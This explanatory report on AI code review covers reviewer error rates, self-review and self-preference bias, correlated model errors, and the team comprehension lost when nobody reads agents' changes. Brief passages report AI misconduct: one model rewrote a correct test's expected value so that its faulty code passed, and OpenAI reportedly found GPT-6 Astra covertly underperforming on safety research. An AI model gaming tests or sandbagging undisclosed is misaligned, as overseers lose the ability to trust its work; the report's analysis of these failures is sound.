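False alarms do more harm if the AI reviewer can block a merge. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers in that role (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*). They used 90 patches that agents had written for the Django web framework, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to stricter tests and a manual check of the labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which could run the code, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting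 that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

More effort helped. Opus 5.5 accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, the lowest rate for any model and setting. Across all nine combinations, the models accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59 percent) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9 percent).

Even with a 9 percent error rate, about half of an AI reviewer's rejections would be mistakes, because most of the patches that reach it are correct. Shen and colleagues found that about 17 of every 100 Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. An AI reviewer with these average rates would reject seven of the 17 wrong patches, let the other ten through, and also reject about seven of the 83 correct ones.

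This score may understate how well the AI reviewers did. The stricter tests come from the project's official fix, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks. Most of the 27 mistaken rejections were for something that the official fix also does, so a few may have been for real weaknesses that the project tolerates. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product has an AI reviewer check every change, so they have no obvious reason to understate how well such reviewers work.

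Older models rejected good code far more often. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short functions with descriptions of what they should do, and asked whether each function matched its description. The models couldn't run any code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26 and 62 percent of the correct functions, depending on the set of problems and the instructions. On one set, GPT-4o rejected 36 percent of the correct functions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 88 percent when it also had to explain its objections and propose a fix.

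Asking for a fix apparently encouraged the models to find something to fix. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, they claimed that the logic was wrong, and in 14 percent they cited a requirement that wasn't in the description. The stricter instructions did reduce the number of faulty functions that GPT-4o accepted. The lower rate of mistaken rejections in Shen and colleagues' study may reflect better models, the ability to run code, or instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters.

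A more thorough AI reviewer may not have to be a noisier one. In the first version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a model told to reread its review and look for missed bugs found more of them but also produced more noise. In the second version, which used more models and three judges, rereading increased both the number of bugs found and the share of useful comments for every model.

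Yang, Yang and colleagues also had the models review versions of the changes with the vulnerability already repaired. The models often wrote almost the same report as before, naming the same function and the same type of flaw. A developer could waste a lot of time on such a false alarm because it is easy to mistake for a correct finding.

### What developers do with AI reviews

Early studies of developers using AI reviewers were discouraging. Yang, He and colleagues summarise two, both of which predate the current models. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, expert developers who started from an AI review focused on the code it flagged and reported more minor issues. They didn't find additional serious issues, save time or feel more confident. Cihan and colleagues studied 4,335 pull requests in industry and found that developers acted on many of an AI reviewer's comments but complained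 of faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close.

Later studies are larger but harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests by who had commented on them. Projects merged 45 percent of the 281 with comments only from AI reviewers and 68 percent of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

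This doesn't show that human review makes a pull request more likely to succeed. AI reviewers comment automatically, whereas maintainers choose which pull requests to spend time on and are more likely to choose those worth merging. A change that nobody wants may only ever get comments from an AI reviewer. The comparison also leaves out pull requests that somebody formally approved or asked the author to change, and some of the "AI reviewers" appear to be conventional security scanners. A higher merge rate isn't always better either, since a good reviewer should stop bad changes.

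Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the lower merge rate. They searched the comments for keywords that suggest a serious problem, and found that in 60 percent of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, fewer than a third of the comments were substantial. But they didn't run the same search on the merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual comments instead, using 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. AI reviewers started more than half of these conversations, nearly always about code from a human account. Over 95 percent of their opening comments were about defects or code improvements. Human reviewers' comments were more varied. In 31 percent of their opening comments on human-written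 code, they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something.

Many of the comments included replacement code that the author could accept directly. Authors adopted 56.5 percent of people's suggestions and 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' suggestions. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 53.7 and 16.7 percent.

Authors adopted roughly 14,600 of the 88,011 suggestions that AI reviewers made and 14,500 of the 25,673 that people made. AI reviewers thus doubled the number of improvements that came from suggestions, but authors had to deal with five AI suggestions that they didn't adopt for each one that they did.

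A suggestion can also be useful without being adopted. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 24 percent of cases the developer fixed the problem in another way, and in 11 percent the developer claimed to have fixed it, though the researchers found no matching edit. Incorrect suggestions were the largest group, at 28.7 percent, and another 16.4 percent were unnecessary. These shares may not apply to the many suggestions that nobody answered.

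Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly more complex on average, while people's made it slightly simpler. Cyclomatic complexity, the measure used, counts the separate paths through a piece of code and rises with every added condition. AI suggestions also added 0.24 lines of code on average, compared with 0.09 for people's. Both differences are tiny for a single suggestion, and some of the added complexity was probably worthwhile, because handling a forgotten case usually takes another condition. But thousands of such suggestions could make a codebase noticeably larger if nobody also suggested simplifying it.

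The data end before the models that did best on CRBugBench came out, so authors may now accept a larger share of AI suggestions. In their replies, people in these projects turned down suggestions that would have broken the code. If a coding agent applied an AI reviewer's suggestions without human review, only automated checks could catch the bad ones.

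## Can an agent review its own work?

An agent can find some of its own mistakes, but it tends to miss those that come from misreading the task, because it reads the task the same way when it reviews. A new session removes the earlier conversation, but the agent still tends to read the task the same way. A different model misses a somewhat different set of defects, but it helps only if it is a good reviewer.

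Nearly half of the respondents to LeadDev's survey reported that their teams already depend on self-review. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the same agent both wrote and reviewed the code in 94 percent of agent-on-agent reviews.

### What the reviewer shares with the author

An agent can review its code in the session where it wrote the code or in a fresh one. A team can also use a different model as the reviewer, which is self-review only in the loose sense that no person takes part.

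| Reviewer | Conversation | Stated assumptions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Fresh session, same model | Not shared | Only those repeated in the code or description | Shared |
| Different model | Not shared | Only those repeated in the code or description | Different, but probably with much of the same data |

While writing the payment retry, the agent may have written that a timeout means the payment failed, so trying again is safe. If the agent rereads the code in the same session, that note is still in the conversation. A fresh-context review, such as the one Anthropic's Claude Code team uses, doesn't include the note unless the agent copied it into a comment or the pull request's description. But the same model may make the same assumption again. A different model may too, if both learned from public code that routinely retries after timeouts.

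### Rereading in the same session

Models rate their own code more generously when they have just written it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be wrong.

A model rated its own patch either in a fresh session, where the patch arrived in the user's message, or in the conversation where it had written the patch. Identical patches scored higher in the original conversation. Scores rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the ratings became less useful for telling them apart. Given one passing and one failing patch of its own, GPT-5 rated the passing one higher about 99 percent of the time in a fresh session. That fell to 92 percent when it rated the patch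 in its next turn, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

The effect varied in size between models but was generally largest when the same model wrote and rated the code. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's side of a conversation, as if Claude had written them, Claude still ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly. Telling a model in a fresh session that it had written the code also made little difference. A team that tests its AI reviewer on other models' code could therefore miss the problem.

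The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they wrote each patch in a single pass. When an agent has already run its code and fixed the obvious faults, the remaining ones are subtler, so 99 percent is too optimistic for a fresh-context review of finished work.

### Starting a fresh session

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in all. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions and scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of findings that match a planted error.

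| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, asked to look again | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session, artifact only | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session, artifact and original request | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0–27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8–29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3% |

The ranges cover reviews with and without the original request. Reading only the artifact in a fresh session beat rereading it in the same session by 1.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only repeated review in the same session did significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

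Song had earlier reported a clear benefit from fresh sessions in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), using the same records. That result came from testing only the first of three runs, where fresh-session review led by 37.2 to 25.7 percent. In the second run, same-session review led by 28.6 to 25.0 percent. Khullar and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for using a fresh session, because it held the patch constant and changed only where it appeared.

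Current models can favour their own code even in a fresh session. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to accept or reject 2,180 implementations each. Every model had contributed 109 pairs, each pairing a wrong implementation with a correct one it had written for the same request. Reviewers could write and run tests, and they didn't know who had written the code.

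| Reviewer | Accepted of its own wrong code | Accepted of other models' wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. None of the ten was a reliable reviewer of its own code or anyone else's. Overall, they judged 53 percent of implementations correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it rejected only 23 percent of the wrong ones, along with 8 percent of the correct ones.

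These scores are far below the same models' results on known bugs, probably because the task was harder. Every wrong implementation came from an agent that had tested its work and declared it finished. Some of the failures may also be due to the requests, which a language model wrote from the hidden tests and no person has yet checked. Both models that tried to solve the requests in advance failed on one in five of them.

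Self-review can still improve a weak draft. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 116 programming puzzles. A fresh session of the same model then inspected each solution and submitted either the original or a corrected version. Self-review raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6 to 84.5 percent, fixing 21 solutions and breaking six. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4 percent because its review fixed three solutions and broke three. Since the reviewer could rewrite the whole program, part of GPT-5.5's gain may come from a second attempt at the puzzle.

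A fresh session can also inherit the view of the agent that wrote the code through its instructions. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept pairs of code samples unchanged and varied only the prompt that asked a model to choose the better one. Cues such as an appeal to authority or a claim that one sample was a refined version changed the verdicts. If the agent that wrote the payment retry also writes the reviewer's prompt and calls the change a reliability improvement, the new session starts with that judgment in its instructions.

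### Bringing in a different model

Song's main result is that a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 together found more of the 150 planted errors than two fresh Claude sessions did. In the first run, the Claude session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7 percent.

Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence, because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. In the artifacts where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant.

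The study has other weaknesses. One person designed and ran it. An agent transcribed the 360 same-model reviews into files without keeping the raw output, and Song discarded one run of 30 after discovering that most of its findings were written into the script that produced the files. The rest remain unverified. Software matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords. All the artifacts were in Korean, but many of the fresh Claude reviews were in English. Claude's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in the first run to 37 and 29 in the others. Only a third of the artifacts were code, and on those a fresh Claude session scored higher than any other model.

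In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the effect of review depended on which model reviewed which. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 89.7 percent, somewhat more than GPT-5.5's own review had. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13, which lowered Claude's rate from 91.4 to 82.8 percent. Claude working alone therefore did better than either pairing. The reviewers couldn't run code and their rewrites went straight into the final answer, so review would probably do less damage on a team that lets the author test and refuse suggestions.

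### Why two reviewers miss the same defects

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the same defects it misses as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 of every 100 defects. If their misses are independent, the second misses 30 percent of the first reviewer's 30, so nine defects get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 15 get past both. If it misses the same 30, the second review adds nothing.

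*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. The study compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. This overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. As AI reviewers improve, a second one may therefore become less useful for catching what the first missed.

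Song's counts can go directly into the calculation because they cover missed errors, while the 60 percent covers choosing the same wrong answer in an exam. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65.

Shared training is only one possible reason that models miss the same defects. Some defects are hard for every reviewer, and two people would also tend to miss the same ones. But people can know things that no model has seen, such as what happened the last time the payment provider went down.

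### Tests that repeat the misreading

Running a test shows only whether the code produces the result the test's writer expected. When an agent writes the test, it takes that result from its own understanding of the request, which also produced the code. If it has misunderstood the request, the code is wrong, but the test passes because its expected result is wrong in the same way. In the payment example, ten more tests with the same fake provider would all pass and still miss the double charge.

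*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests first, then revises its code and tests together. Most of its failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar pattern confirmatory self-testing. In that study, agents wrote programs to judge other solutions, some of which imposed conditions the task didn't require. In eight of 16 such cases, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition, so the tests didn't reveal the mistake.

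An agent may even change a correct test to match faulty code. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K3 was simulating how a metal deforms and had written a test with the right expected stress. When its code gave a different answer, Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that agreed with the code, so the test passed. The unchanged code then failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

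Passing self-written tests is therefore weak evidence that the work is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built features in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. Only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage, the pass rate on the hidden tests was only five points higher when the agent's final self-test had passed (52.9 percent) than when it had failed (47.9 percent).

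A session that writes tests from the request alone, before it sees any code, can't fit the tests to the code, but it can still misread the request. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests this way, between 44 and 70 percent of the working test suites rejected the human developers' correct implementation.

### Is self-preference bias or correct judgement?

A model may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because its answer is better. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by looking only at cases where the model's answer is wrong. Even then, the model may not be biased, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, and might choose the same wrong answer if someone else had written it.

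In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers when judging. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, it was judging badly but not favouring itself. Poor judging accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. The remaining self-preference appeared more often in larger models. On short Python problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs an average 25.8 percent chance of being the better answer, about ten points more than it gave other models' wrong programs. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was only half a point.

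Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, make a stronger case that models favor their own answers. They paired answers of nearly equal quality, so a fair judge would have little reason to prefer its own. Across 20 models, the more capable judges were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. However, the questions were not about code, and two other language models decided which answers were close in quality.

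For code review, better judgement can't be the whole explanation, because Khullar and colleagues compared a patch with itself, and Cuadron and Gupta knew from hidden tests which code was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta's GPT reviewers also rejected 45 to 61 percent of other models' correct code but only 14 to 34 percent of their own. They might have accepted fewer of other models' mistakes because those mistakes were more obvious, but that doesn't explain the difference for correct code.

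A shared interpretation of the request would explain this result. The reviewer accepts code that matches its own interpretation and objects to other interpretations, whether or not they are right. If so, hiding the author's name won't help, and it didn't in this experiment. The reviewer needs information from outside the model, such as a test someone else wrote or a person who knows what the request meant.

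### What agents fix and what they leave out

Agents are better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents series of 20 requests on the same codebase, each building on the agent's earlier work. Without feedback, the agents finished with fully working code in 51 percent of the series. The figure rose to 59 percent when agents received a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. The repairs sometimes broke other features. The message came from hidden tests that an ordinary team wouldn't have, but a person could give the same warning by trying each feature before requesting the next.

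The mistakes discussed so far are honest ones. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. If an agent doesn't disclose a problem while doing the work, its self-review can't be relied on to report it.

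## What does a team learn from review, and can anything replace that?

Reviewing introduces developers to code they have never edited and helps people across a company share information. Researchers have measured both effects only indirectly, and a large study that looked for improvement in developers' later work after their code was reviewed mostly didn't find it. When an agent writes a change and nobody reads it, nobody on the team learns how it works. Explanations and diagrams produced afterwards may provide some of that understanding, but there is little evidence on how much, and they can't include knowledge that nobody wrote down.

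### Three kinds of learning

"Knowledge sharing" can mean several things. A reviewer may learn the codebase, such as which file handles refunds and why. An author may become a better programmer when a colleague suggests a simpler way to write a loop. Both may learn what their colleagues are doing, so that two people don't build the same feature. Bacchelli and Bird treat knowledge transfer and team awareness as separate benefits of review.

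A substitute for review may provide one kind of learning without the others. A new developer can learn how the checkout works from good documentation, but she won't learn from it that someone is rewriting the checkout code this week.

### Getting to know the codebase

Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, counted the files each developer had changed, then added those the developer had only reviewed. The median developer on Google's Chrome browser had changed 24 files and knew 43 when reviewed files were included, an increase of 79 percent. Across the projects, the increase ranged from 66 percent for the Android operating system to 150 percent for Microsoft's SQL project.

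The count treats a file as known if the developer took part in a review that included it, so it tends to overstate what developers know. Someone who approved the change after a glance counts the same as someone who studied it for an hour. Dorner, Mendez and colleagues (2023) object in *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* that they know of no evidence that seeing files in review reliably makes developers more fluent in the code.

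Two findings fit the idea that reviewers learn. Sadowski and colleagues repeated the count at Google and found that developers reviewed largely different files from the ones they edited, so reviewing took them to unfamiliar code. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers' comments became more useful as they reviewed the same part of the codebase again. The usefulness of comments is closer to a measure of understanding than a file count is, although some of those reviewers may also have edited the code between reviews.

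### How far news could travel

Reviews can also carry information from one team to another. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss a change on Monday, and Ben and Chloe discuss another on Wednesday. Ben can tell Chloe something Ana mentioned, but Chloe's news can't reach Ana through these two reviews, because the first ended before the second began.

Dorner and colleagues traced all such routes through four weeks of reviews at three companies.

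| Company | People taking part in reviews | Share the median person could reach | Share the best-connected person could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | 364 | 72% | 85% |
| Spotify | 1,730 | 72% | 85% |
| Microsoft | 37,103 | 30% | 71% |

The median route between two people took three reviews at Trivago and four at Spotify.

These figures are upper bounds. The simulation assumes that people remember everything from every review and pass all of it on in every later one. But Ben is unlikely to bring up Monday's payment retry in a discussion of the search page. Microsoft's figures may also include bots that the researchers couldn't identify. Fourteen accounts each contributed to more than 500 reviews in the four weeks, and the busiest contributed to 8,249, or about 50 per working hour.

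The simulation therefore shows only that review networks are connected well enough for information to leave a team. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) repeated the analysis with open-source projects and found none that exceeded the companies' upper bound. The best-connected person on Android could reach 78 percent of the network. *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (Dorner, Mendez and Zabardast, 2024) proposed measuring how much information actually moves by studying reviews that developers link to one another and checking how far they overlap in people, teams and components.

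A review can pass information between people only if at least two take part. If the person who prompted the agent counts as the author, a second person joined the discussion less often on agents' pull requests than on people's in Agarwal and colleagues' data. Agents' work therefore creates fewer of the connections that the simulation depends on, even if a person reads every line.

### Does review make better programmers?

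If authors learn from review, their later changes should improve. Caulo, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review*, tested this on 32,062 reviewed pull requests by 728 developers who had joined GitHub in 2015. The researchers divided the pull requests into four groups by how many reviewed pull requests the author had already submitted, from 19 or fewer to more than 110. They expected authors who had been reviewed more often to have more changes accepted, wait less time, and receive fewer and friendlier comments.

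Most of these improvements didn't appear. Acceptance rates, waiting times and the tone of comments were nearly the same in all four groups. The more experienced authors' pull requests drew somewhat more general discussion, but no more comments on specific lines. Caulo and colleagues thought this might be a sign of learning, assuming that experienced authors were submitting more complex changes.

When the researchers grouped pull requests by how many edits the author had already made, acceptance rates rose slightly with experience and waiting times fell slightly. Past edits therefore predicted both outcomes a little better than past reviews did.

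The study doesn't show that code authors learn nothing from review, because experienced programmers may take on harder work, which would hide any improvement. Caulo and colleagues cite a report that Erich Gamma, the master developer of the programming tool Eclipse, was its second most defect-prone developer. They measured only what authors learned, so the result doesn't apply to reviewers. They remain convinced that review spreads knowledge and suspect that their measures failed to capture it.

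Sadowski and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern at Google, where developers received fewer comments per change the longer they had worked there. They suggested that review was educating the developers. But reviewers may also comment less because they trust an experienced colleague. Rising approval rates for agents' code are ambiguous for the same reason.

The evidence that review teaches a team its codebase is therefore stronger than the evidence that it teaches general programming skill. When an agent bypasses review, the team probably loses more knowledge of its own product than programming skill.

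### What is missing when nobody reads the change

As programmers write code, they form a mental model of how it behaves, why it is written that way and what would break if they changed it. In 1985, the computer scientist Peter Naur called this a theory of the program. A reviewer forms a less detailed model by reading the change and asking about it. When an agent writes the payment retry and nobody reads it, the agent's user knows what she asked for, but no one on the team has worked out what happens after a timeout.

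Comprehension debt grows with each such change. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman and contrasts it with technical debt, the future work created by shortcuts in the code. An analysis program can detect many kinds of bad code, but not gaps in the developers' knowledge. The code may be tidy and pass its tests, and those gaps may become obvious only when somebody has to change it.

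Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, use a different name for much the same idea. They stress that a gap in one person's understanding is harmless if a colleague can fill it, but becomes a problem when nobody can. A second reader makes that less likely and protects the team if the first person leaves.

Teams often know they are taking on this debt. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, most of whom also use agents in their own work. One said that a week's edits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another described moving on as long as the code ran, then having no idea where to begin when it needed restructuring.

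### Do people understand code they had a model write?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well people understood code they had written themselves and code a model had helped them produce. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted bugs in the two finished programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had not been told in advance that they would have to find them.

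| Code | Planted bugs found | Average time searching | Estimated time per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants finished checking their own code 20 percent faster and found 11 percent more bugs in it. Both figures compare simple averages. The researchers tested time per bug for significance, adjusting for differences in tasks and experience. By that measure, people were about 22 percent faster on handwritten code than on code produced with the model, a barely significant difference (p = 0.043). The advantage of model-produced code over unseen code was much larger and clearly significant.

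Some of the difference is due to memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the bugs they found in handwritten code and 34 percent of those in model-written code. The advantage might shrink after a few months, when people have forgotten both.

The loss was also small compared with the time saved. Participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with the model, also a significant difference, and then took about 30 seconds longer to look for bugs. But each task involved writing only a single method. The loss may be much larger for a developer who needs to understand 20,000 lines from an agent.

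Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. They acknowledge that people may engage less with the code when a stronger model gets it right the first time, or may find its code easier to follow. In an unplanned analysis, participants who kept more of the model's lines, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug.

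Oertel and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, whose results are mixed:

- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI generate the code.
- Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance without improving their comprehension, though people who checked their work often understood it better.
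- Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between the AI and no-AI conditions among 21 participants, but those who let the AI steer struggled to explain the work or apply it elsewhere.

These experiments cast doubt on some of the tools companies use to find out who understands their code. One is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Companies estimate it from authorship records, assuming that people understand what they wrote. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has made such measures meaningless, because a developer whose name is on a change may now understand it fully or not at all.

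Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that Wheeler goes too far, since people understood code they had produced with a model much better than code they had never seen. But their participants had to fit the model's answers into a program themselves. Someone who lets an agent edit and merge a dozen files may understand the code little better than someone who has never seen it. Wheeler predicts that teams whose records look healthy but whose members understand little will have trouble resolving incidents, and checking this prediction would be a useful test of his claim.

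### Does reviewing an agent's code restore understanding?

In the experiments above, people wrote code with AI, whereas a reviewer reads a finished change. *(Im)Paired Programming* comes closer to testing the effect of review. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot, then asked them about their own code. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, the agent users scored substantially lower than the chatbot users on questions about what the code contained and what it was for.

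Agent users who chose to review the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them all automatically, but less than the average chatbot user. Reviewing may therefore recover some of the understanding that people lose by not writing the code.

The students chose how carefully to review, so the difference may not be due to reviewing. Those who went file by file also tended to score higher on what appears to be a measure of their background, and might have understood more anyway. The students were also reviewing code they had requested themselves. An independent reviewer starts without knowing the request, but may ask questions that the person who made it wouldn't. A better test would randomly assign developers to review an agent's changes or skip the review, then have both groups repair the same code a month later.

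Agent users also understood their code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments. This is only a correlation, but if it holds up, a reviewer who asks an agent to remove duplicate functions or needless comments may help the team understand the code as well as maintain it.

### Explanations, diagrams and walkthroughs

A team could let the agent merge its work and explain it afterwards, most simply in a written summary. Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students on a software project and found that some used AI to learn by asking for explanations or rewriting generated code until they understood it. Others pasted in code that worked and had trouble changing it later. The diaries don't measure what either group understood, but they suggest that an explanation helps mainly people who make an effort to use it.

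An explanation can also be wrong. Ahmad points out that people ask AI for help because they lack the knowledge they would need to notice its errors. If the agent treats a timeout as a failed payment, its summary of the retry will probably repeat the mistake, and a colleague who reads only the summary will learn it as fact.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious aid, a diagram that shows what each part of a project does and updates as the agent works. The study randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent with or without the diagram. Each developer completed three tasks that built on one another, then took a test on the resulting code.

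Developers with the diagram had a median score of 6 out of 16 on the main comprehension measure, almost the same as the 5.5 without it. They seemed to know more about how parts of the project fitted together and less about where particular code was, but with eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger that the diagram helped people keep up their pace. Without it, developers took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it hardly slowed down.

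Both groups' poor understanding is more worrying for a team that relies on tests. Every developer passed all the automated tests on every task, yet the typical developer earned only about a third of the comprehension points, even with the project open during the exam. All eight people with the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. Only a language model graded the answers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but passing the tests clearly didn't require much understanding.

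Other substitutes require people to do more of the work. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other informal sources, in which practitioners recommended recording the reasons for design decisions, keeping changes small enough to review, and holding regular sessions to share knowledge. Practitioners also recommended comprehension gates, which require developers to show that they understand the code before it is merged. These recommendations come from experience, and Tavantzis and colleagues didn't test whether they work.

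In a walkthrough, a developer explains a change to colleagues, much as one person paraphrased the code aloud in Fagan's inspections. This should work better than a generated summary because the listeners can ask questions and the speaker can't easily hide a gap in her understanding. A developer who has to explain a payment retry may realise that she doesn't know what happens if the provider has already taken the money. But someone still has to read the code beforehand. If the agent also writes the speaker's notes, the walkthrough may teach the team no more than a summary would.

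Rotating ownership means giving responsibility for each part of the code to a different developer every few months. The new owner has to fix and extend the code, which probably teaches more than reading it does. Rotation also gives the team a second person who knows the code, as review would. These benefits depend on the new owner doing some of the work herself rather than forwarding every request to an agent.

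Walkthroughs and rotation could also show people what their colleagues are doing, which a private conversation with an agent can't. But they take time, and a team that adopts both may save little time by skipping review.

### Asking the agent when the need arises

Developers can also leave the code unread until they need to know something about it, then ask an agent. This has an advantage over review because a reviewer may forget most of a change before the knowledge becomes useful, while an agent can read the current code and answer in minutes.

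An agent can answer questions whose answers are in the code, such as every place where the shop charges a card, or why one order produced three requests to the provider. But one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees explained that developers pass on some knowledge only by word of mouth. He could ask a colleague why she had written something a certain way, but the model couldn't.

A team can write more of this knowledge down. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 people who build agents, and 84 percent rated it effective to turn recurring knowledge, such as project conventions and past pitfalls, into instructions for agents. Nearly as many favoured having the agent stop and ask a person when it lacked information, which works only if the person knows the answer.

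Writing things down is also harder if nobody discusses the changes. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers often ask questions just to understand a change, which AI reviewers rarely do. When a reviewer asks why the retry stops after three attempts, the author's reply records the reason. If no one asks, an agent working on the code later may find no explanation.

### Does a team still need to understand its code?

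A team can reasonably argue that it never fully understood its software. Developers have always used libraries they haven't read, and on a large product each person knows only a small part. They manage because they can find out what they need when they need it. If an agent can find it out faster than a colleague can, insisting that two people understand every change may be a habit from a time when finding answers in the code was slow.

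Agents can also repair what they wrote. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described giving the agent any bug that people couldn't understand, letting it find and fix the cause, then running tests to check that nothing else broke. Another imagined keeping only the specifications, tests and supporting systems, and having an agent regenerate the program when needed. People would then need to understand what the software should do but not how the current version does it. The case for relying on agents this way grows stronger as models improve, and Oertel and colleagues' figures suggest that on small tasks the time saved can far outweigh the loss of understanding.

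The argument depends on agents diagnosing nearly every failure. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop of giving a model an error message, receiving new code, and getting another error. Newer models will get stuck less often, but the remaining failures will be the difficult ones, and people who have had little practice with the code will have to fix them.

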